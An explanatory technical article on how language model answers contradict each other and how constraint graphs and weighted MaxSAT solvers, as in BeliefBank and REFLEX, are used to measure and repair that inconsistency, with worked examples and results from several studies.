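# Belief graphs and constraint solving for consistent language model beliefs

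## What a model's belief is and how contradictions are counted

A language model can give answers that cannot all be true. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) report in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* that Macaw, a question-answering model, answered yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?", yes to "Does a bird have feet?" and no to "Does a sparrow have feet?". The first two answers rule out the third, so we can tell that at least one answer is wrong without looking up any facts.

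Since 2021 researchers have built several methods on that observation. These methods represent a model's answers as a network of statements linked by rules, such as "if something is a bird, it has feet". A constraint solver then searches for the true/false labels with the lowest total penalty for broken rules. Most of the methods correct the answers without changing the language model under test (the base model). A smaller line of work edits one answer inside the model and records which other answers change. Both approaches need a definition of what counts as a model's belief and a way to count contradictions.

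### When a model believes a statement

Most of this literature deliberately uses a simple definition of belief. In *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023), a model believes X if it answers yes to the question "Is X true?". The paper uses the word "belief" rather than "knowledge" because the answers may be wrong. It also mentions a stricter definition, which requires the model to answer yes to paraphrases and implications of X as well. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same group, illustrates this stricter requirement. A model that believes eagles are birds should also agree that an eagle is a type of bird, that eagles have feathers and that eagles lay eggs.

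Under the stricter definition, Macaw only half believes that a sparrow is a bird, because it denies something that follows from it. That description is defensible, and Mitchell and colleagues remark that in such cases it is hard to tell what the model's "true" belief is. But the strict definition excludes most contradictions before they can be counted, because a statement no longer qualifies as a belief if the model denies its implications. The thin definition lets these contradictions be counted, but under it a reworded question can change the belief.

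In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) treat having beliefs as a matter of degree. They argue that an entity with beliefs should respond to new information and show some logical consistency, but that a strict standard would also exclude many beliefs people hold. The very small 2021 models they tested, with about 100 million parameters, scored under 70% on consistency across paraphrases.

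BeliefBank stores each belief as a sentence, a true or false label, and a strength between 0 and 1, for example "a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9. The strength is the confidence that the model outputs with its yes or no answer. The label false means that the model believes the opposite, so a no to "a poodle is a bird" counts as the belief that a poodle is not a bird. This convention assumes that the model would say yes to the negated question, but some models don't.

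### Statements and rules

Here, a statement is a sentence that is either true or false. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "a sparrow is a bird" entails "a sparrow is an animal". Two statements contradict each other if they cannot both be true. "Rex is a bird" and "Rex is a fish" contradict each other, but both are false if Rex is a dog. Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so a model makes an error if it affirms both "a sparrow has feet" and "a sparrow does not have feet", or if it denies both.

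A constraint, or rule, expresses these relations as requirements on labels. It has a condition and a conclusion. For example, if "X is a dog" is true, "X has a tail" should be true. Replacing X with "a poodle" makes the rule link two concrete statements. An entailment takes one rule, but BeliefBank writes a contradiction as two: if X is a bird, X is not a fish, and if X is a fish, X is not a bird. A condition can also join several statements. The sparrow case needs this when spelled out in full, because "a sparrow is a bird" and "birds have feet" only together entail "a sparrow has feet". BeliefBank uses only single conditions because it builds the general fact into the rule, while the 2023 system accepts joint conditions.

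Most everyday rules have exceptions; some dogs, for example, have no tail. Each rule therefore has a weight, which is the penalty for breaking it. In BeliefBank's example, the rule that dogs have tails has a weight of 0.8. A soft rule has a finite penalty, while a hard rule has an infinite one, so a solver must satisfy it regardless of any other penalties. In the 2023 system, the rule that at least one option of a multiple-choice question is true is hard, and the rule that no more than one is true is soft. The statements and rules together form a constraint graph.

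### The consistency score

For BeliefBank, Kassner and colleagues borrowed a measure from Li and colleagues (2019). A rule is applicable when the model believes its condition. It is broken when the model believes the condition and rejects the conclusion. Then

$$\tau = \frac{\text{number of broken rules}}{\text{number of applicable rules}}, \qquad \text{consistency} = 1 - \tau.$$

Ten rules could apply to a sparrow. Six have the condition "it is a bird", and their conclusions are that it has feet, has feathers, has wings, lays eggs, is an animal and is not a fish. Two others are "if it has wings, it can fly" and "if it is an animal, it needs food". The last two have the condition "it is a fish", and their conclusions are that it has gills and that it is not a bird. If a model says that a sparrow is a bird and an animal, has feathers and wings, lays eggs and needs food, but denies that it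 has feet, can fly or is a fish, then the two fish rules do not apply, because the model does not believe their condition. The model breaks two of the eight rules that do apply, the ones about feet and flying, so τ is 2/8 = 0.25 and consistency is 0.75.

Small changes to these answers bring out some odd behaviour in the score.

| Answers about the sparrow | Applicable rules | Broken rules | Consistency |
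|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 8 | 2 | 0.75 |
| As above, but the model also denies that it is a bird | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| It is a fish with gills, an animal, and needs food; the model denies the rest | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| The model denies every statement | 0 | 0 | undefined |

If the model denies that a sparrow is a bird, it breaks fewer rules than before, but its score falls because five rules it had satisfied are no longer counted. The model that takes a sparrow for a fish is perfectly consistent but wrong. The model that denies everything has no score, because τ becomes 0/0. Every rule in the example has a premise that something is true, as do the kinds of rule in BeliefBank's dataset. Adding each rule's contrapositive ("if it has no wings, it is not a bird") would change nothing logically, but the all-denying model would then satisfy every reversed entailment and score a perfect 1.

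So the score depends on how the rules were written as well as on the model. It leaves out contradictions that no rule covers, and it ignores the rules' weights. Breaking a rule with a penalty of 0.1 lowers the score as much as breaking one with a penalty of 1, although the solver minimises total penalty and so counts the second ten times as heavily.

For these reasons researchers report the score next to an accuracy measure, usually F1, which combines the share of a model's yes answers that are right with the share of true statements it says yes to. A model that always answers no gets an F1 of 0, but it would score well on plain accuracy because most of the correct answers in BeliefBank's data are no. On that data Mitchell and colleagues measured two sizes of Macaw before any repair and found consistency of 0.835 for the smaller and 0.871 for the larger, with F1 of 0.831 and 0.855. A consistency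 of 0.871 means the larger model broke about one in eight applicable rules.

### Two kinds of belief graph

Researchers use the term "belief graph" for two different objects. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner and colleagues use it for a constraint graph, which they treat as a factor graph. This is a network of variables (the statements) and factors (the rules), where each factor scores a combination of true and false values and the product of the scores ranks complete assignments. Giving a statement a value that contradicts the model's own answer adds a penalty equal to the model's confidence in that answer, and breaking a rule adds a penalty equal to the rule's weight. The best assignment has the lowest total penalty. Arrows run from condition to conclusion only to make the graph easier to read. Influence runs both ways, so a false conclusion casts doubt on the condition.

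Hase and colleagues use the term "belief graph" differently. They change one of a model's beliefs by editing its weights, check which other answers change, and draw an arrow from the edited belief to each of those. "Update graph" is a clearer name for this. An update graph records the connections found in one particular network, whereas a constraint graph records the connections that ought to exist between statements. Many of the connections Hase and colleagues found were nonsensical. The arrows in an update graph are directional, since editing u may change v while editing v leaves u unchanged.

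Belief graphs and constraint solving both build on older work in artificial intelligence. In 1959, John McCarthy proposed representing a program's beliefs as formal propositions and letting a reasoning process work out what follows from them. Johan de Kleer's 1986 work on belief maintenance belongs to the tradition of truth maintenance systems, programs that track which assumptions support which conclusions so they can withdraw a conclusion when its support fails. A closer ancestor is the cleaning of knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts about entities and their relations. Software that extracts these facts from text makes many mistakes, so Pujara and colleagues (2013) took the noisy candidate facts, the extractor's confidence in each and a set of soft rules, and searched for the most consistent graph. BeliefBank describes its reasoning step as similar, with a language model as the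 noisy source.

### How inconsistent recent models are

Mitchell and colleagues published the Macaw scores in 2022, but the models date from 2021. Several groups have tested later models, each measuring something slightly different from τ.

In their survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) sort logical consistency into types, including negation, implication and transitivity (if p implies q and q implies r, then p must imply r). They classify the sparrow case under transitivity. Their evidence on negation is thin, with only one example and no failure rate. Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, answered true both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether an albatross is not an organism. They attribute this example to one paper in the introduction and to a different paper later. More usefully, they note that improving one type of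 consistency does not necessarily improve another, and that checking transitivity over n statements takes on the order of n³ comparisons.

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, answered correctly in all 30 samples. By the usual test of confidence, the model knew these facts perfectly. Adding misleading context to the prompt cut its accuracy from 100% to 33.8%. In the paper's printed example, a group of peers agrees on the wrong name for a Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, and the model drops its correct answer.

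Xu and colleagues suspected that a fact survives such pressure better when the model also knows the facts around it. They built 2,000 questions, each with about eight related ones on prerequisites, implications and associated themes, and computed a neighbour-consistency score

$$S = p^{*}\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i\Big)^{1/m},$$

where $p^{*}$ is how often the model gets the main question right and $p_i$ how often it gets neighbour $i$ right. If it always answers the main question and seven of eight neighbours correctly, and the eighth one time in ten, S is about 0.75. If it never gets the eighth right, S is 0. Among questions with a perfect $p^{*}$, the researchers compared the 35% with the highest scores and the 35% with the lowest. Under pressure from peers, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 points in the high group and 28.8 in the low group. The gap was of similar size in Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2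 and the reasoning version of Qwen3, which lost least overall (11.3 against 22.6 points).

This supports the idea that a model's beliefs depend partly on how they are connected. But it gives little information about how often those beliefs contradict each other, because the score multiplies rates of correct answers. A neighbourhood that is wrong but perfectly coherent scores as badly as one full of contradictions.

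In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) come closer to measuring the relations between beliefs. They use the model's hidden states, the activations it computes for a sentence, rather than its answers. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on these states, labels each sentence true, false or neither, and a sentence labeled true counts as a belief. For each belief P and every other statement x that the model does not reject, they feed the model the sentence "Given x, P" and check whether support for P stays above the level of the weakest belief. The stability of P is the share of these statements for which it does. In their motivating example, a model holds "Oslo is in Norway" as firmly as "Paris is in France" but also finds the conflicting statement "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible.

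Across 12 open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, all from 2024 or early 2025, typical stability was 0.88 for statements about where cities are, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for what drugs treat. A second test checked whether the probabilities for P, for x and for "given x, P" fit together under a three-valued logic of conditionals. At most 0.21% of pairs fit exactly in any model and domain, but most needed only a small correction, with a median of 1.5 percentage points per probability for cities and 6.2 for definitions. The same data therefore look far more consistent when judged by the size of the correction than by the share of exact fits.

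It is less settled whether stability predicts behaviour. Dies and colleagues paired beliefs of equal strength but unequal stability and challenged the model three times about each. On average, the less stable belief moved more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and domain, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in that direction in only 11. They caution that the absolute scores depend on the probe and on the method used to estimate the conditional probabilities, so the ranking of beliefs is safer to use than the scores themselves.

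The freshest evidence is from October 2026 and concerns stated probabilities. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models for the chances of future events and checked the replies against three requirements:

- an event and its complement must add up to 100%;
- a narrower event must not be likelier than a broader one that contains it;
- two wordings of the same event must get the same probability.

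They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B on ten scenarios for each requirement. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the violation rate exceeded 50% for almost every pairing of model and requirement. Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not, a total of 123%. It gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. Anyone who took those numbers as fair prices for bets would be certain to lose money, which philosophers call a Dutch book.

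When Filbry and colleagues asked the related questions in one dialogue, violations fell to 10% for Gemini and to one of 30 scenarios for Gemma. Qwen 2.5, the oldest of the three models and the only one without a reasoning mode, also improved markedly. The researchers conclude that the models can apply the elementary rules of probability but lack a persistent common representation that would carry their commitments from one conversation to the next.

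The rate for separate chats probably overstates the problem somewhat. Any deviation counts, so 50% plus 55% is as much a violation as 35% plus 88%, and in the tests with nested events one reversal among six events is enough. Some of the mismatches may also be sampling noise. A model whose estimate varies between 30% and 35% from one chat to the next will fail the rewording test even if the wording has no effect on it. Even so, the difference between the two settings is large. It matters for methods that collect a model's answers one question at a time, because contradictions are much more common in that setting. BeliefBank, the earliest of these methods, tried using a solver to correct the stored answers and a prompt to remind the model of its earlier ones.

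## Repairing stored answers with a constraint solver

BeliefBank leaves the base model unchanged and adds a memory that stores the model's answers to yes/no questions, along with its confidence in each. When stored answers conflict, there are usually several ways to remove the conflict. To choose one, Kassner and colleagues set a penalty for each changed answer and each broken rule, then use a solver to find the set of answers with the lowest total penalty. This is a weighted maximum satisfiability (weighted MaxSAT) problem.

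### Turning beliefs and rules into clauses

The satisfiability problem, SAT, is to determine whether any assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. SAT solvers take the formula as a list of clauses. Each clause joins variables or negated variables with "or", so an assignment satisfies it if at least one of them is true. When no assignment satisfies every clause, the MaxSAT problem is to find one that satisfies as many as possible. In the weighted version, every clause has a weight, and the solution is an assignment whose unsatisfied clauses have the smallest total weight. A list can also mix hard clauses, which must be satisfied, with soft ones, which need not be.

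*Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three variables. The hard clauses are "x₁ or x₂" and "not x₂, or x₃". The soft clauses are "not x₁", with weight 1, and "not x₃", with weight 3. The first hard clause requires x₁ or x₂ to be true. Making x₁ true breaks the soft clause with weight 1. Making x₂ true forces x₃ to be true, which breaks the soft clause with weight 3. The best assignment breaks the least total soft-clause weight, so it makes x₁ true and the other two false.

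Beliefs and rules both fit this format. The belief that a poodle is a dog, held with confidence 0.9, becomes a clause with a single alternative, "a poodle is a dog", and weight 0.9. If the model had answered no, the clause would be "not: a poodle is a dog". A rule of the form "if p then q" fails only when p is true and q is false, so it means the same as "not p, or q". The rule that dogs have tails becomes "a poodle is not a dog, or a poodle has a tail", with weight 0.8. The solver then looks for the labels x that minimise

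$$\text{cost}(x) = \lambda \sum_i c_i\,[x_i \neq l_i] \;+\; \sum_j w_j\,[x \text{ breaks rule } j],$$

where $l_i$ is the model's own label for statement $i$, $c_i$ is its confidence in that label, $w_j$ is the weight of rule $j$, and each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise.

The first sum penalises departures from the model's answers and the second penalises broken rules. λ sets the weight of the first sum relative to the second. With a very large λ, the solver returns the model's answers unchanged. With λ = 0, the answers have no influence, and any labels that obey the rules are equally good. Kassner and colleagues chose λ using calibration data kept separate from the test questions. Only the ratios between the penalties matter, since multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change how the possible labellings rank.

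### A worked repair

Kassner and colleagues report that their model, Macaw, answered yes when asked whether a pine is a plant and whether it is a vertebrate. The solver rejected the second answer. The example below uses invented weights, with λ = 1, to show how the calculation reaches that result.

The model believes that a pine is a plant (0.9), a tree (0.9) and a vertebrate (0.6). The rules are that plants are not vertebrates (1.0), that vertebrates are not plants (1.0) and that trees are plants (0.8). Each of the three statements about the pine can be labeled true or false, which gives eight combinations. The last column of the table gives the probability of each combination, under an interpretation explained below.

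| Plant | Tree | Vertebrate | Penalty for changed answers | Penalty for broken rules | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.37 |
| yes | no | no | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.12 |
| no | no | yes | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.11 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.09 |
| no | yes | no | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.07 |
| no | no | no | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.06 |
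| yes | no | yes | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 0.04 |

Leaving the answers unchanged gives a penalty of 2.0, because calling a pine both a plant and a vertebrate violates the exclusion in both directions. Changing the "plant" answer to no gives a penalty of 1.7, with 0.9 for the change and 0.8 because the pine is then a tree but not a plant. Changing the "vertebrate" answer to no gives a penalty of 0.6 and violates no constraints, so the solver makes that change.

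The belief about trees can change which answer the solver keeps. Suppose the model had been slightly surer of the wrong answer, with 0.95 for "vertebrate" and 0.9 for "plant". If those were its only two beliefs, the solver would wrongly drop "plant" because doing so carries the smaller penalty. With "tree" also in the memory, the penalty is 1.7 for dropping "plant" and 0.95 for dropping "vertebrate", so the solver correctly drops "vertebrate". Fewer true beliefs usually depend on a false belief than on a true one, and the method relies on this.

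Confidence breaks ties when the network doesn't favor either of two conflicting beliefs. The repair method in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) gives every deletion the same weight, so it would have no basis for choosing if the only conflict were between "plant" and "vertebrate". The paper lists weighting claims by confidence or reliability as a possible extension.

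"Plants are not vertebrates" and "vertebrates are not plants" become the same clause, "not a plant, or not a vertebrate", so writing the exclusion in both directions doubles its weight without adding any logical content. A large λ can also leave a contradiction in place. Dropping "vertebrate" carries a penalty of 0.6λ, which exceeds the 2.0 penalty for changing nothing once λ is above about 3.3. If the exclusion were written in one direction only, the limit would be about 1.7.

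### The same calculation as a probability

The procedure also has a reading in terms of probability. In REFLEX, the system from *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner and colleagues give every statement and every rule a weight of exp(−cost). The weight is 1 when an assignment agrees with the model's answer or satisfies the rule, and it is smaller otherwise. The weight of a whole assignment is the product

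$$W(x) = \prod_k e^{-\text{cost}_k(x)} = e^{-\sum_k \text{cost}_k(x)}.$$

Dividing W by its sum over all possible assignments gives a probability for each one. Because the exponential falls as the total cost rises, the assignment with the least cost has the greatest weight and probability. This assignment is the target by the REFLEX paper's own definition, though the paper mistakenly describes the target as having the "minimum overall weight". The same sentence in the paper goes on to give the correct objective, which is to minimise the sum of costs.

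In probabilistic reasoning, the most probable complete assignment is called the most probable explanation, or MPE. Park (2002), in *Using Weighted MAX-SAT Engines to Solve MPE*, gave a simple translation of this problem into weighted MaxSAT. He found that approximate MaxSAT methods often produced far better solutions than earlier local search methods designed for MPE. Sang, Beame and Kautz, in *A Dynamic Approach to MPE and Weighted MAX-SAT*, described reductions between the two problems and solved both with one algorithm. REFLEX relies on this work when it passes its graph to a MaxSAT solver.

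The reading also shows how much the solver's output leaves out. In the pine example, the winning assignment has a probability of only 0.37. The four rows in which a pine is a plant add up to 0.64, yet the solver just outputs yes. The output also doesn't show whether the best repair won clearly, won narrowly or tied with another.

These probabilities also differ from the model's confidences. A belief with confidence 0.9 that appears in no rule has a penalty of 0.9, so its probability of being true comes out as 1/(1 + e^(−0.9)), or about 0.71. To get 0.9 back, the penalty would have to be the log odds, ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The mismatch is worst for answers on which the model is undecided. A confidence of 0.5 between yes and no carries no information and has log odds of zero, but BeliefBank's encoding still assigns a penalty of 0.5 for overturning the answer. Tuning λ corrects the overall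 scale of the penalties but not this distortion.

### How hard the problem is, and how solvers handle it

Trying every combination of true and false works for three statements, but BeliefBank's test data has about 147 statements per animal or plant, which allows more than 10⁴⁴ combinations. Weighted MaxSAT is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Even when every clause has at most two alternatives, as "not p, or q" does, minimizing the total weight of the violated clauses is NP-hard, although checking whether all the clauses can hold together is easy.

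Fast approximate algorithms exist, but their guarantees are too loose for this purpose. The best known guarantee is about 80% of the clause weight that an optimal solution would satisfy. In the pine example, the best assignment satisfies a weight of 4.6. An algorithm could meet the guarantee with labels that make a pine a plant but not a tree, which satisfy 3.7.

Kassner and colleagues write that weighted MaxSAT has efficient algorithms with guarantees. The guarantee that matters is optimality. If an exact solver finishes, it has found the best assignment, but it may take very long to finish. BeliefBank's structure helps because each rule has one variable, X, which stands for the same animal or plant throughout the rule. No rule links a statement about poodles to one about swallows, so the problem splits into smaller, separate ones for each entity.

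BeliefBank uses Z3, a general-purpose solver from Microsoft Research. *νZ* (Bjørner, Phan and Fleckenstein, 2015) describes the part of Z3 that handles optimisation, which accepts soft constraints with decimal weights and includes several MaxSAT algorithms. One of them, WMax, adds up the penalties as it tries out assignments and abandons any line of search whose total exceeds the best found so far. A user can stop it at any moment and keep the best assignment. MaxRes, which Bjørner and colleagues found to perform much better in general, starts as if every soft constraint can be satisfied and raises its estimate of the total penalty only when necessary. According to the *Advanced Topics* page in Microsoft's Z3 guide, MaxRes is now the default.

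The pine example shows how MaxRes proceeds:

1. It asks whether all the clauses can hold at once. They can't, and the underlying solver returns a core, which is a set of clauses that cannot all be true together. Here the core can be "plant" (0.9), "vertebrate" (0.6) and the exclusion (2.0).
2. Any assignment must break at least one clause in the core, so the final cost is at least the smallest weight in it, 0.6.
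3. It subtracts 0.6 from all three clauses. That leaves "plant" at 0.3 and the exclusion at 1.4, and "vertebrate" disappears. In exchange it adds the clause "plant or vertebrate" with weight 0.6, so that an assignment which breaks more than one clause of the core still pays for the extra damage.
4. It asks again whether everything can hold. It can, with a pine as a plant, a tree and no vertebrate. The lower bound of 0.6 is therefore the exact answer.

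MaxRes tried none of the other seven combinations, which is how such solvers can handle problems far too large to enumerate. Bjørner and colleagues report that νZ solved 361 of 410 weighted industrial problems from the 2014 MaxSAT competition, taking from half a second to half an hour on each. They also report that longest-path problems with about 300 clauses took less than 0.05 seconds and those with about 3,000 took between 1 and 36 seconds, while those with about 30,000 ran out of time. One entity in BeliefBank produces a few thousand clauses at most, so it falls within the workable range, although a problem's difficulty also depends on how its clauses interact.

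REFLEX uses a different solver, RC2, which is also core-guided and makes a series of calls to a SAT solver (Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva, *RC2*). After each core, it adds a constraint that allows a limited number of the core's members to fail. RC2 began as a demonstration for PySAT, a Python toolkit for SAT solvers, and ranked first among exact solvers in both the weighted and unweighted categories at the 2018 and 2019 MaxSAT Evaluations. The PySAT documentation includes a run on three soft statements of weight 1, no two of which can be true together. RC2 finds a core and raises the cost to 1, finds another and raises it to 2, and then succeeds. Three different assignments share that optimal cost. The same would happen if a model affirmed three mutually exclusive statements with equal confidence, and the solver's choice among them would be arbitrary.

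Orvalho and colleagues tested whether recent language models can do this kind of calculation themselves, using scheduling and similar problems with hard rules and weighted preferences. In their introductory example, six jobs must run one at a time, some before others. GPT-5.5, reasoning step by step, put job 1 before job 2 although the rules required the opposite. When it wrote a program that passed the problem to a MaxSAT solver, the resulting schedule was optimal. Across the 75 test problems, models that answered directly rarely produced a schedule or selection that obeyed the hard rules, while those that used a solver had over 80% of their solutions accepted in some settings. The problems don't involve beliefs, so the study supports only the claim that exact optimisation is still better left to a solver.

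The solver's guarantee covers only the clauses it receives, and translating a complicated rule into clauses can distort its weight. *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025) warns that common translations do not preserve weights correctly. For example, the usual translation splits the rule "if it is a bird, it has feathers and wings" into "not a bird, or feathers" and "not a bird, or wings". If the rule has a weight of 1 and both clauses keep that weight, a bird with neither feathers nor wings incurs a penalty of 2 instead of 1. BeliefBank avoids this because each of its rules has a single condition and becomes a single clause.

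### The memory and the feedback prompt

The solver can only change labels after the model has answered. BeliefBank's other mechanism, which Kassner and colleagues call feedback, is meant to improve the answer itself. Before the model answers a new question, the system adds three stored beliefs about the same animal or plant to the prompt. For example, Macaw answered yes when asked whether swallows have gills, but answered no when the prompt included its own earlier answer that swallows are not fish.

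Kassner and colleagues compared two ways to choose the three beliefs. The simpler one picks them at random from everything stored about the entity. The other uses the constraint graph to find the beliefs that would clash most strongly with a possible answer. Suppose the question is whether a poodle is an animal. Answering no would clash with the stored beliefs that a poodle is a dog and that a poodle is a mammal, so both are good candidates. The system also checks which beliefs would clash with a yes, then keeps the three with the strongest clashes across both answers. If it finds no clashing belief, it uses a random one about the entity. Using three beliefs worked best in practice.

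No solver runs at this step, and the model may ignore the reminders. The reminders may also be false, since they come from the same model. Kassner and colleagues speculate that reminders help by directing the model's attention to a relevant fact or by settling an ambiguity. For example, "A swallow has wings" makes it clear that the question is about the bird.

The combined system processes questions in batches. After each batch, the solver runs over all the answers so far and updates the memory, which the prompts for the next batch then draw on. In the version without feedback, the solver starts from the model's raw answers each time, so it can reverse an early flip if later answers support the original answer.

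### The data

To test this, Kassner and colleagues built a dataset of rules and facts about animals and plants. They took facts about 121 common concepts, such as "mammal", from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge. They kept six kinds of fact, including what a thing is, what it has and what it can do, and removed the false ones by hand. The remaining facts gave 1,836 implications. They also assumed that neighbouring categories in a taxonomy exclude each other, which is roughly true of categories like "bird" and "fish". This added 388 mutually exclusive pairs, each written as two rules, bringing the total to 2,612 rules.

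The implications come with weaker backward rules, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog, or a cat, or ...", continuing through every listed thing with a tail. Without them, the solver could satisfy many forward rules with little penalty by labelling statements false. For example, a poodle that isn't a dog, a mammal or an animal breaks none of the forward rules about dogs, mammals or animals. The backward rules penalize such labels by requiring a thing with a tail to belong to some category.

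*Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) is a superseded first draft of the paper. Its weights came from three crowd workers, who judged how often each rule held on a scale from always to never. In the final version, one weight covers all the forward implications and exclusions, and another covers the backward rules. The researchers tested combinations of values on 1,072 development facts about seven entities and kept the one with the highest F1 after the solver had run. The method therefore uses some labelled data, though it doesn't train the language model. The final backward rules are also more sensible than the draft's, which went straight from "has a tail" to "is a dog".

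To create the facts, the researchers chose 85 animals and plants and inserted each into the rules. They labelled by hand the statements that no other statement implied, such as "a poodle is a dog", and used the rules to derive the remaining labels. This produced 12,525 labelled sentences, considerably more of them false than true. Kassner and colleagues call the labels "silver" because the rules have exceptions, which makes the labels less reliable than full human annotation.

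### What the two mechanisms achieved

The base model was Macaw-large, a 2021 question-answering model trained on about 400,000 question-answer pairs. The system asked the test questions in ten equal batches, and the researchers scored the whole memory after each batch. The scores below are percentages.

| System | F1, batch 1 | F1, batch 5 | F1, batch 10 | Consistency, batch 1 | Consistency, batch 5 | Consistency, batch 10 |
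|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw answers | 69.2 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 73.2 | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| Feedback, random beliefs on the entity | 69.2 | 77.0 | 77.8 | 73.2 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Feedback, most relevant beliefs | 69.2 | 76.8 | 79.5 | 73.2 | 80.6 | 81.0 |
| Solver | 72.3 | 80.1 | 85.8 | 98.2 | 96.3 | 96.0 |
| Relevant feedback and solver | 72.4 | 83.6 | 86.6 | 98.8 | 97.9 | 97.0 |

By the end, the solver had raised F1 by 16.5 points over the raw answers, and adding feedback raised it another 0.8. Feedback helped more at the halfway point, when the combined system was 3.5 points ahead of the solver alone, but the gap narrowed as the memory filled. This is probably because the solver needs many answers about a pine to identify the one that is out of place, whereas feedback can help as soon as the memory holds one useful belief.

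Consistency and accuracy often did not improve together. After the first batch, the solver had already raised consistency to 98.2%, but F1 had risen only about three points. With so few answers stored, the solver could remove nearly all the contradictions but had little evidence about which answers were wrong. Random feedback raised F1 by 8.5 points over the run but left consistency unchanged.

Most errors in Macaw's raw answers were false yeses. Macaw answered yes to about 98% of the true statements (its recall), but only about 54% of its yes answers were correct (its precision). Some of the false yeses were bizarre, such as "a poodle is a bathroom". A solver with several hundred exclusion rules is well suited to correcting such errors because a false yes tends to conflict with several true ones. A model that answered no too often would violate fewer exclusion rules, so the same rules might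 well improve its answers less.

Kassner and colleagues also tested feedback drawn from a complete set of answers. They first collected raw answers to all the questions, then asked every question again with the most relevant of the other answers in the prompt. F1 was 74.5, against 79.5 in the ordinary batched run, where relevant feedback built up batch by batch and the early questions had little to draw on. The batched run did better because its feedback was more accurate. In the re-asking test, the feedback consisted entirely of raw answers, and nearly half of the raw yes answers were false. In the batched run, later questions received answers that earlier feedback had already improved. As a further check, the researchers put beliefs about other entities into the prompt. This gave an F1 of about 72 and a consistency of about 74, which they judged to be no significant change from the raw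 model.

These raw scores are well below those that Mitchell and colleagues reported a year later for two sizes of Macaw on BeliefBank data. Even the smaller model reached an F1 of 83.1 without repair, so the figures from the two papers are not directly comparable. The size of the gain in the 2021 experiment also depends on its low starting point, because a model that does not make mistakes such as calling a poodle a bathroom has fewer errors of the kind that the rules catch.

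### How the repairs go wrong

The solver sometimes turns a correct answer into a wrong one. For example, Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver flipped the answer. Several rules gave weak evidence that a rat is a cat, because Macaw had also answered that rats catch mice and have tails. Together these rules outweighed both Macaw's answer and a strong constraint that a rat is not a feline.

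For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that the model denies that a rat is a cat with confidence 0.9, and that accepting it would break one strong rule with weight 1.0. Flipping the answer then carries a penalty of 1.9. Now add seven backward rules of weight 0.3, each of which lists the animals that have some feature of the rat, and suppose that "cat" is on every list and "rat" on none. If the model denies all the other animals on the lists, its correct answers break all seven rules, for a penalty of 2.1. Calling the rat a cat satisfies all seven rules for the smaller penalty of 1.9, so the solver flips the answer.

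The error comes from treating the rules as independent evidence. Having a tail, having fur and catching mice tend to occur together, so seven such features are much weaker evidence than seven independent clues would be. In the probabilistic reading, however, each rule contributes a factor of e^0.3, about 1.35, and seven of them multiply to more than 8. Kassner and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive to the number of rules and their weights, even after tuning. Making the exclusions hard would not reliably prevent the error, because a hard exclusion only forbids two labels from being true together. Suppose the strong rule in the example is a hard rule that rodents are not cats, and the model believes with confidence 0.9 that a rat is a rodent. If no other rule depends on that belief, the solver can drop it and still call the rat a cat, for a penalty of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, which is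 less than the 2.1 for breaking the seven rules. The exclusions also assume that neighbouring categories never overlap, and where they do, a hard rule would force an error that a soft one could avoid.

Feedback has a different weakness because its results depend on the order of the questions. In one case, the model had wrongly answered that a poodle is not a mammal. When the system later used this answer as a reminder, the model changed its correct answer that a poodle is a dog to a wrong one. Selecting beliefs by relevance can make this worse, because it favours the beliefs that would clash most with the right answer if they are wrong. The new wrong answer then goes into the memory and can also serve as a reminder. Overall, feedback corrected answers more often than it made them wrong, since relevant feedback still raised F1 by ten points. Early errors did lower the final scores, however,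 which improved when a person corrected the beliefs stored after the first batch.

### Scoring the solver on its own rules

The rise in consistency from 72.5% to 96.0% is weak evidence that the method works. The solver minimises the total weight of broken rules, and the score counts broken rules from the same list, so any working solver would score highly. Setting λ to zero would push consistency to nearly 100% but discard all the model's answers. The 96.0% shows that the solver ran properly and that repairing the remaining 4% of applicable rules would have added more to the total penalty than leaving them broken.

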